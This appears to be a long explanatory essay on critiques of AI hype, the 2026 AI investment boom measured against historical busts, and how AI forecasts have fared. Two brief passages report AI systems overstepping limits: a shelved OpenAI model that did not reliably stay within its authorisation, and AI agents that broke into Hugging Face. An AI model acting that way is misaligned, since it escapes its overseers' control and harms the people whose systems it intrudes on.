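AI companies are unusual in claiming that their own products may be extremely dangerous. Some critics regard this as hype too. In his essay *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), the historian Lee Vinsel called it "criti-hype", meaning criticism that draws on hype and adds to it. He was mainly targeting academics and journalists who believed a company's boasts but presented them as frightening instead of hopeful. For example, a critic who says that social media companies can control our minds has accepted the companies' sales pitch to advertisers.

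Vinsel borrowed a related phrase, "wishful worries", from the historian David Brock. The phrase describes problems that would be nice to have, because they would mean that the technology worked. People who worry about them may neglect the harm that a less impressive technology is already doing.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply this reasoning to AI in *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that "boosters", who promise abundance, and "doomers", who fear extinction, both mistakenly believe that companies are about to build an enormously powerful machine. In their view, the term "AI" is marketing, and talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms such as badly paid data work, the use of artists' work without consent and unreliable automated decisions about people's lives.

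Some evidence supports them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 and held back the full version for fear of misuse. Newspapers reported that it was too dangerous to release, and a fairly obscure research model became famous. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked US senators to create an agency to license the most powerful models. Large companies can usually afford a licence more easily than small ones, although Altman also said the rules should not burden smaller firms.

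These examples support the claim that warnings can raise a company's profile, but they are weaker evidence that the company issued them for that purpose. OpenAI might have held GPT-2 back out of honest caution and still benefited from the publicity. The sociology of expectations predicts such cases, because a belief that brings in money and recruits can spread even if everyone who holds it is sincere.

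The charge of commercial self-interest also fits some people badly. I. J. Good wrote about machines more intelligent than people in the 1960s, long before anyone had such a product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. His departure is good evidence that he means what he says, but he can be sincere and still be wrong, as he was in his mistaken prediction about radiologists.

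The training pauses of 2026 suggested that developers took some dangers seriously, and OpenAI later gave up a product launch too. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up sales by shelving it, whereas a company that treated danger only as advertising would have had every reason to publicise the risk and sell the model anyway.

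The decision is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that the companies do not believe their own warnings. It is much weaker evidence that the warnings are right, because a security flaw was reason enough to act, as with the pauses. Axios had also reported that Senator Josh Hawley was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, so the company had another reason to be careful. No one outside OpenAI knows how much the delay cost, since the company could keep selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

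Withholding a model can hurt a company and still bring it good publicity. Readers who learn of the decision may conclude that the model is astonishingly capable, as they did with GPT-2. Bender and Hanna could accept that OpenAI acted in good faith and still object to the impression its decision gave readers.

A person's motive for giving a warning doesn't determine whether it is true. Bender and Hanna advise people to ask of any claim about AI what exactly the system does and how it was evaluated, and the same questions apply to warnings. The claim that AI agents broke into Hugging Face is well supported, because METR investigated what the agents did and has no model of its own to sell. The claim that a future system could wipe out humanity has not been tested in a comparable way.

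## What do past investment booms suggest about the money going into AI?

Investors also risk money on the claims about AI they choose to believe. In October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected their capital expenditure (spending on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets) to reach $720 billion to $740 billion that year (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts this at nearly three times the level two years earlier.

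In an investment boom, spending on a technology and the share prices of companies tied to it rise rapidly. A bust follows if those prices collapse, and spending often collapses too. By late 2026 AI had clearly had a boom, and share prices had begun to fall. Earlier booms can help us judge how likely a bust is and what would be left after one.

### Britain's railway mania

Britain's railway mania of the 1840s was larger relative to the economy than the AI boom. Railway companies spent nearly 7 per cent of GDP on construction in 1847, the peak year, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010). In Fortune (2026), the financial historian Liaquat Ahamed puts projected AI spending over the next few years at 2 to 3 per cent of GDP.

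Railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845, two years before railway spending did, because investors paid for them in instalments. They paid a small deposit and had to pay the rest whenever the company called for it. Many had signed up for more than they could afford, hoping to sell at a profit before the calls came. When prices dropped they still had to pay, and those who sold other shares to raise the money pushed prices down further. By 1850 railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their value.

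Odlyzko argues that investors could have foreseen the problem from figures available at the time, and a rough calculation supports him. Between 1844 and 1847 Parliament authorised companies to raise about £250 million for new lines. To pay investors 8 per cent, those lines needed to earn £20 million a year after running costs. In 1845 all the country's railways took in only about £6 million before costs. Their revenue more than doubled by 1850, to about £13 million, which was far too little. Companies never built about a third of the authorised lines, which lowered the earnings needed, but revenue still fell short.

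The public benefited from the railway lines that companies finished. Britain's network grew from about 2,000 miles at the end of 1843 to about 6,000 in 1850, and passenger journeys more than doubled over the next ten years.

Odlyzko's *This Time Is Different* (2010) also describes a large railway boom that ended well. The British railway mania of the 1830s looked just as reckless to sceptics but eventually rewarded its investors. Their success probably encouraged the investors of the 1840s. Few people now remember the earlier boom, so busts seem more inevitable than they are.

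### The dot-com and telecoms boom

In the late 1990s, investors bought shares in dot-com companies and in the telecoms companies that built networks for them. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, give the example of eToys, an online toy shop worth $7.7 billion in February 2000. That was 35 per cent more than Toys "R" Us was worth, though the chain sold as much in a day as eToys did in a year. eToys closed in March 2001, when its shares cost 9 cents. The Nasdaq Composite share index rose about fivefold between August 1995 and March 2000 and then lost 77 per cent by September 2002.

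The telecoms companies spent far more on physical equipment. In the five years after a 1996 law opened the American market to more competition, they invested about $500 billion, or roughly 1 per cent of GDP a year, and borrowed much of it. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a claim the network company WorldCom helped to spread. In 1998 Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, his colleague at AT&T's research laboratories, checked the data and found that traffic was doubling about once a year.

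Traffic that doubles every year grows 16-fold in four years, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 25,000-fold. Anyone who planned a network for the faster rate and got the slower one would build far too much capacity, even though 16-fold growth is extraordinary.

Telecoms suppliers made the dot-com bust worse by lending customers the money to buy their equipment, a practice called vendor financing, as Chi Onwurah explains in *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble* (2026). Onwurah, now a British politician, was an engineer at a supplier that went bankrupt. If a supplier lends a customer $100 million to buy its equipment, it can report $100 million in sales. If the customer then fails, the supplier loses both the loan and the future orders. WorldCom and another network builder, Global Crossing, went bankrupt, and the equipment makers Nortel and Lucent lost about 99 per cent of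 their share value.

When the telecoms boom ended, companies were using only a few per cent of the new fibre-optic cable. Some spare capacity was sensible, since digging a trench costs much more than putting extra fibres in it, but companies had laid far more than they needed. In 2003 a Singapore company paid $250 million for 61.5 per cent of Global Crossing, which had listed assets of $22.4 billion when it went bankrupt. Because new owners had paid so little, they could sell capacity cheaply, which later helped video services such as YouTube and Netflix reach millions of homes.

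### How often do booms end in a bust?

Two famous busts cannot tell us how often booms end badly. To avoid judging only from busts, Goldfarb and Kirsch chose 58 major innovations from between 1850 and 1970, whether or not a bubble had followed. (The publisher advertises 88 technologies, but Goldfarb and Kirsch give the figure of 58 in their introduction.)

They read the newspapers of the time and collected share prices where records existed. They concluded that four conditions make a bubble more likely:

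- People are uncertain how anyone will make money from the technology.
- Investors can buy "pure-play" companies, whose fortunes depend almost entirely on it.
- A persuasive story about its future leads many people to the same belief.
- Novice investors are putting money in.

In 2025 Goldfarb told Wired that AI scored 8 on a scale of 0 to 8. Anthropic has since listed its shares, so investors can buy into another company whose only business is AI.

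However, part of the result is true by definition. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a rise and fall in prices a "bubble" only if many novices were investing and a persuasive story was circulating, so they were bound to find novices and stories in every bubble. The first two conditions do not have this problem. A high score is a reason to think that AI attracts speculation, but it does not show when prices might fall or by how much.

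William Gildea's *Borrowed Time* (2026) examines nearly 800 technologies from three centuries and identifies about 200 booms that needed a physical buildout, including British bicycle-making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. About three in four of these booms ended in a bust, according to Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*. In those busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak. If Gildea had prices for every bust, about three in eight of all the booms led to a fall of 58 per cent or more.

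Gildea's study has not been peer-reviewed. His rate may be too high because historians are more likely to miss a boom that pays off than one that ends in a crash, which leaves behind bankruptcies and angry investors.

Deutsche Bank's analysts compared AI with 18 earlier technologies from the past 200 years. According to Teleborsa's *Dalle ferrovie all'AI* (2026), eight of the 18 had gone through a "shakeout", which the analysts defined as a heavy fall in share prices during which companies also left the industry. From their peaks, radio shares lost 97 per cent after inflation and internet shares 92 per cent, but shares in personal computer companies lost only 12 per cent. For the British railways of 1845, the analysts calculated a fall of 51 per cent rather than two-thirds, so the measured size of a crash depends on which shares and dates analysts choose.

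The bank studied only technologies that changed the world. Its sample therefore leaves out booms in technologies that flopped, whose investors probably did worse.

The rate was 44 per cent for Deutsche Bank's shakeouts and about 75 per cent for Gildea's busts. Goetzmann's was only about 15 per cent, but it was for whole national stock markets. AI is closest to Gildea's booms because it needs so much construction, although its biggest spenders also have large businesses in advertising, software and shopping. For companies that depend almost entirely on AI, any estimate between about 40 and 75 per cent is defensible.

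An AI bust would also affect more investors than most earlier busts did. Deutsche Bank's analysts calculated that AI companies made up about 37 per cent of the value of the 100 largest American companies in 2025 and still make up about 30 per cent. Apart from the railways, the closest earlier technology fell almost 20 percentage points short of that.

### Five warning signs

Deutsche Bank's analysts also identified five signs that had preceded past peaks and said that three were present for AI. Press reports differ on which three. Newmoney (2026), citing CNBC, gives the same list as Teleborsa, but Minfin's *Deutsche Bank назвав три сигнали піку ринку ШІ* gives a different third sign.

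| Sign | Threshold | Present for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid price rise | The technology's shares double within two years | Yes |
| Beating the market | They outperform other shares by 50 percentage points in two years | Yes |
| Concentration | An index that gives large companies more weight beats an equally weighted one by 25 per cent | Yes in Minfin, no in the other two |
| New companies | The number of listed companies doubles in three years | No |
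| High valuation | The CAPE ratio is more than 1.5 times its 20-year average | No in Minfin, yes in the other two |

The third sign is more likely to be high valuation, because Teleborsa gives the fullest account and CNBC's list agrees with it. The CAPE ratio, a measure of valuation, divides share prices by companies' average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. For the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the ratio is higher than at any time except around the 2000 peak. Yet on 1 December the index traded at about 17 times expected earnings, the lowest multiple since 2023, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026).

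Both figures can be right because analysts expect companies to earn far more than they did over the past decade. Whether shares look reasonably priced or very expensive depends on whether an investor trusts those forecasts.

The bank's analysts also looked at seven computing technologies, from mainframes to smartphones. Shares tied to each technology typically reached their largest lead over the market about 5.4 years after it took off, and lost half of that lead by the tenth year. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI would reach the 5.4-year mark around May 2028. Seven cases are too few to support a date, and the analysts present their five signs as measures of vulnerability, not timing. Nearly all eight shakeouts also needed a trigger, such as a recession or a shortage of credit.

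### Can revenue catch up with the spending?

Investors in AI can compare revenue with what the new assets must earn, a calculation that railway investors neglected. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres in service today. In past busts, companies had built capacity before they had customers to pay for it, so AI is in a stronger position than the railways of 1845 or the fibre networks of 1999.

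But companies are still building. To cover the data centres they have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow about 2.7-fold, which is 64 per cent a year or about 13 per cent a quarter. The best-known AI companies have been growing much faster. The investor Dan Niles told CNBC that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 75 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 48 per cent in the third, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic was supposed to save the AI trade. What went wrong?* (2026).

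If their growth kept slowing at that rate, however, their revenue would only about double over the next two years. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and these companies' sales are not the same as revenue from data centres, but the margin could still disappear quickly.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also losing money. Niles put their combined losses at about $8.4 billion in the third quarter, up from $7.9 billion in the second, which he blames on a price war between them. Because the two companies are major customers of the data centres, some of the revenue that seems to justify building them comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's investors. Swedroe similarly writes in *Risks to AI Capex from Overestimating Demand* that the largest cloud companies added about $700 billion of contracts in two quarters, but much of the growth came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which can honour those contracts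 only if they keep raising money.

Onwurah thinks the circular deals of the 1990s have returned. Nvidia owns a large stake in a company that uses Nvidia chips to supply Anthropic with computing power. Microsoft has invested over $13 billion in OpenAI, which also buys Microsoft's cloud services. A supplier may have good reasons to invest in a promising customer, but if OpenAI failed, Microsoft would lose both its investment and a large customer.

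The biggest companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits, but most of them no longer can. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, together spent about $45 billion more than their operations brought in. A year earlier they had $36 billion left over, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which cites the Financial Times. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that five large technology companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year.

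Alphabet has also committed to more than $1 trillion of future purchases, leases and other obligations, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). It will have to pay some of this even if investors lose their enthusiasm, just as railway shareholders had to pay the calls on their shares. Companies can back out more easily than those shareholders could, since they can still cut some chip orders before delivery.

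Alphabet can fall back on its advertising business. The companies in most danger are the "neoclouds", smaller firms that borrow heavily to build data centres and rent out the computers. On 25 November the yield on bonds sold by one of them, CoreWeave, reached almost 18 per cent, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). A yield is the annual return a buyer would earn if the company paid its debts in full, and investors demand one that high only when they seriously doubt it will. The weakest borrowers therefore faced a shortage of credit, one of the triggers of past shakeouts.

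### Why did AI shares fall in late 2026?

The Nasdaq Composite reached a record high on 6 October 2026. By 20 November it had fallen 17.9 per cent, and shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had fallen 47.5 per cent, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). AFP calculated that the seven largest technology companies lost more than $4 trillion in value in about six weeks (The Standard, 2026).

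Reporters and analysts gave many reasons for the fall, including several in The Business Times' *Wall Street asks what can save AI trade after Anthropic wipeout*.

| Cause | What happened | Why it could lower AI share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | US inflation rose in October, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December | Data centres cost more to finance, and distant profits are worth less today |
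| Limits on data centres | Voters backed local limits in the November elections, and Democrats who opposed new data centres did well | Companies may have to build more slowly and at greater cost |
| Nvidia's management | Jensen Huang lost his post as chief executive in a scandal over possible leaks to China | Investors lost confidence in the company's leadership |
| Export controls | Congress examined sales of AI chips to Chinese companies | Chipmakers may lose customers in Asia |
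| Tariffs | The US government proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners | Imported equipment may cost more |
| Debt and circular deals | Insurance against defaults by several technology companies reached record prices | Some borrowers may fail and take their suppliers' sales with them |
| Weak pricing power | OpenAI and Anthropic fought a price war | AI companies earn less from each customer |

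Huang has said that he does not believe he gave away confidential information, and Nvidia had reinstated him by 2 December.

None of these causes involves discovering that AI systems work less well than people thought. The last comes closest, because it concerns what customers will pay. Anna Wong of Bloomberg Economics concluded from Anthropic's accounts that leading AI companies struggle to charge enough to justify their spending. But rapid progress may also lead to a price war, because customers can bargain hard when several companies sell similarly good models.

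Explanations of daily price movements are partly guesswork. On the day after the elections, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, another American share index, rose 3 per cent, its best performance after a midterm vote since 1982. The next day the S&P 500 fell 4.4 per cent. In *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, Stanciuc (2026) linked the fall to the same elections.

Anthropic's shares are an even better reason not to treat share prices as a measure of AI models' ability, because the price swung widely within twelve days and the company's models can hardly have changed that much in that time. Anthropic sold the shares at $83 each when it joined the stock market on 19 November. They ended the first day 17 per cent higher, fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and reached $110.76 on 1 December.

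On 25 November the Nasdaq-100 was also briefly 20 per cent below its record, but American shares recovered most of their early losses by the end of the day, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). By 2 December the Nasdaq Composite was only about 10.5 per cent below its October record and up 6.2 per cent for the year, based on closing figures in La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026). Nvidia was still more than a third below its peak. Interest rates remained a threat. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.08 per cent, and traders were almost certain of a rate rise on 9 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

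A fall of this size could be the start of a bust or a passing scare. At the end of 2000, nine months after the dot-com peak, the S&P 500 had lost only about 15 per cent, according to a Wall Street Journal comparison relayed by Fakti.bg (2026). It went on to lose nearly half its value. The recovery doesn't show which it is either, since the Nasdaq rose by about a third between May and July 2000 before falling much further.

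Professional forecasters disagreed too. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic’s record IPO* that in November Capital Economics said the falls "have further to run", while Goldman Sachs still expected the S&P 500 to reach 8,700, about 21 per cent above its level at the time.

### What would be left after a bust?

People often take comfort in the idea that useful infrastructure outlasts the companies that built it. FA Magazine (2025) points out that railway tracks and fibre-optic cables stayed in place when their builders went bankrupt. An article from Duke University applies the same reasoning to AI data centres.

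Most of the money in an AI data centre buys equipment that ages much faster than railway track or fibre-optic cable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes on Nvidia's products. Large technology companies generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. The investor Michael Burry argues that this is too long, because Nvidia brings out better chips so often that the old ones lose their value in two or three years. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, replied that customers were still renting all of the company's chips of a model from 2020.

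Even if Intrator is right, AI chips could not sit unused for years and still be useful, as fibre could. A cable that nobody used in 2001 could carry films in 2010 once its owner attached newer equipment to the ends, but a chip left idle for nine years would be nearly worthless.

But the other 30 to 40 per cent of the cost pays for the things that take longest to replace, including the land, the building, the cooling system and the grid connection, which may take years to get. A buyer could take over a bankrupt company's site and install newer chips. Those chips might need more cooling than the building was designed for, but the power connection would keep its value.

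Software and engineering knowledge would also survive. Anyone can keep running a model whose developer has published its weights, and the weights of private models would probably pass to whoever bought the company. Software doesn't wear out, although models soon fall behind newer ones. Engineers who lose their jobs take their knowledge with them.

After a bust, new users might also take over the chips quickly. Customers are already paying for AI computing, whereas telecoms companies laid fibre years before anyone needed it. A university or small company that bought chips at a tenth of their original price could use them at once. A bust would therefore leave something useful behind, but probably less for each dollar spent than the railway mania did. The original investors would still lose money, as they did in the earlier busts.

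### Would a bust mean that AI does not work?

AI investors could lose their money even if the technology works, as many railway and dot-com investors did. But a bust sometimes exposes a weak technology, and customers' behaviour is the best way to tell. If companies cancelled their AI subscriptions because the systems made too many mistakes, even as prices fell, that would be evidence that the technology was weak. If use kept rising while the providers lost money, the problem would be their prices or costs. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 fit the second pattern better. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew by almost half while their losses increased, and Amazon's cloud business grew 39 per cent.

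A bust could limit what future systems can do, because investors and lenders pay for much of the computing power. If lower share prices made borrowing harder, companies might postpone data centres. Chipmakers would then sell less, their shares would fall too, and raising money would become harder still. Because the bust itself would have slowed progress, the slowdown wouldn't prove that investors had been right to leave.

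Falling share prices had barely begun to slow AI spending by October 2026. Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered computing capacity late, and Alphabet said it would spend significantly more in 2027. Both companies made those plans before the worst of the November sell-off, so their 2027 spending will be a better test of whether falling share prices are slowing AI's development.

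## Have forecasts about AI promised too much or too little?

Whether AI investors paid too much depends partly on how far they can trust forecasts about AI. For decades, nearly all of these forecasts were about one distant event, the arrival of a machine as capable as a person. Forecasters now also predict next year's test scores, revenue and use, and those predictions are much easier to check.

### Always twenty years away

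*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range.

Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 experts had predicted AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, as had 13 of 33 non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. One explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work sound relevant but is too distant to embarrass them during their current career. Armstrong and Sotala rejected another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

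Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their spreadsheet had no column for whether each person was an expert. They had apparently relied on the column for how each person reached the prediction, and read the entry "expert authority" as meaning that the person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good therefore appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

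Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the predictors' actual fields.

| Group | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The cluster remained, but it was strongest among people who had chosen to work on AGI. This is unsurprising, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. The groups are small, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse".

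AI Impacts (2015), a research project that edited the same dataset, found that survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later than similar people did in public statements. This supports the suspicion that published predictions make the field look more optimistic than it was.

The wording of a survey question can matter even more. In a 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers gave answers 69 years apart to two questions that are close in meaning. They estimated a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116.

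### Did forecasters underestimate test scores?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In late 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

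A reader of the institute's article pointed out, however, that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, or three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 solved two more than all four together. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a higher score of 53 per cent for the end of 2025, perhaps because the questions change over time. The forecast of 14 per cent was too low on either figure.

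Another group, surveyed by the website AI Digest at the end of 2024, did much better at predicting AI progress in the coming year. The 421 respondents, many of them young AI professionals, gave a median forecast of 40 per cent for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and the best model reached 40.7 per cent. They were slightly too optimistic about one programming test and 20 percentage points too low on a hacking test, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

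OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which gave some forecasters a large hint. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3 scored 24 per cent on FrontierMath, already above the median forecast made before the announcement. But the forecasts in an older survey, taken well before ChatGPT, were also fairly accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared 352 AI scientists' answers about 32 milestones with what had happened six years later and judged them "just right" overall.

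Todd, who sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too low. After progress sped up in 2024, he hedged between the new trend and the older, slower one. He also expected scores to rise by a fixed amount each year when they were compounding. If a score rises from 2 to 4 per cent in a year, someone who adds 2 points a year will expect 10 per cent after three more years, but if the score keeps doubling it will reach 32 per cent.

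The largest misses were in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

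In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, but mathematicians had not yet validated the proof when Todd wrote in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the company's model Claude. The Russian edition of Inc. reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology finished independent technical checks a week later and that the main ones succeeded. The Clay Institute, which awards the prizes, had not recognised this proof.

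If either proof stands, the researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem where nobody can predict when it will be solved, because solving it takes a new idea and not just more work.

METR tests models on tasks that are closer to ordinary jobs than pure mathematics is. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026 METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. By May 2026 the figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR considers its tasks too few or too easy to measure longer horizons reliably. A stricter version of the measure requires success 80 per cent of the time. Most of the forecasters Todd compared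 expected that horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April.

### How fast was "AI 2027"?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated and numerical predictions in which AI systems take over the work of AI researchers during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) rated the pace of progress on each measure, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. It estimated that overall progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

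The scenario's accuracy varied widely between measures. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI was speeding up research less than predicted, mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario.

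By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. Part of the increase may come from a change of method, since the group dropped its mid-2025 test predictions, including the one it missed on SWE-bench. The group was also grading its own work, though it did list embarrassing failures, such as the prediction that China would have merged its AI projects under state direction by then.

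*AI 2027* was one of the most aggressive detailed scenarios published. Progress at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace is still much faster than most people expected. Nor was the scenario quite a failed promise, since it described what its authors thought was the single most likely path, and one of them, Eli Lifland, put his own median for an AI better than the best human programmers at 2030.

### When do people now expect AGI?

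Some forecasts for AGI have moved closer, as would be expected if forecasters kept underestimating test scores, but the best-known public forecast, on Metaculus, has moved slightly further away. The website combines its users' predictions, and its median date for the first general AI system went from 2031 in December 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026.

The forecast date for AGI can move later even as AI progress speeds up. To count as AGI on Metaculus, a system must also control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, and better software alone will not achieve that. The median also moves later when years pass without AGI, because forecasters have to drop the dates that have passed. A second Metaculus question has an easier test that needs no robot, and its median in July was August 2028.

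People inside the industry have mostly moved the other way. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shortened his estimate twice in ten months, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He also acknowledged using urgent language partly to get governments and economists to pay attention. Kokotajlo forecasts a narrower milestone, the "automated coder", defined as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write code. He moved his forecast more than a year earlier in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

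| Forecaster | Event | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | General AI, including a robot test | 2031 (December 2024) | October 2032 (July 2026) |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI | 5 to 10 years away (December 2025) | 2028 or 2029 (October 2026) |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | AGI by 2028 | 50% | 65% (November 2026) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 (around January 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
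| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI that beats top professionals | | 2050 (spring 2026) |
| State of AI Report | AGI, undefined | | 2027 (October 2026) |

These dates refer to different events, so they cannot simply be averaged. The Forecasting Research Institute requires an AI to outperform the top tenth of specialists in 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts this with the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicts "AGI 2027" without saying what would count as AGI.

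That omission is odd because State of AI Report is more open about its record than most. It has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, and 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 did not. It will need to define AGI before it can grade the latest one. In October 2026, 22 per cent of the 103 researchers polled by the news site Cybernews said that AGI already exists, while 52 per cent said it would take a fundamental breakthrough, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

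### Ability, use and profit

Better models have not yet changed most businesses much. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, as measured by the same Census Bureau question. The consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent.

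AI should show its value first in programming. In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. They found no corresponding rise in downloads.

A gap that large can arise even if the tools work well. Suppose writing code takes 36 per cent of the time needed to release a program, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast, the whole job takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77 per cent of the old time, so they can release about 30 per cent more programs. Even if writing code took no time, they could release only about 56 per cent more. The 36 per cent figure is invented to fit the gap, which may also arise because programmers are producing code that nobody needs.

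The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but become useful only as fast as sceptics predict. An earlier analysis by an Open Philanthropy researcher partly supports him, finding that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on tests and, to a lesser extent, overestimated economic indicators. More recent forecasts fit this pattern less neatly.

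| Subject | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | Median expert: 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey: 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey: 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Overall progress in 2025 | *AI 2027*: 100% of its own pace | About 65% | Too high |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey: $16 billion a year | $30.4 billion | Too low |
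| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% | Too low |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Most forecasters: none | None yet | Almost none |
| AI agents "join the workforce" in 2025 | Sam Altman: yes | Graded as a miss | Too high |

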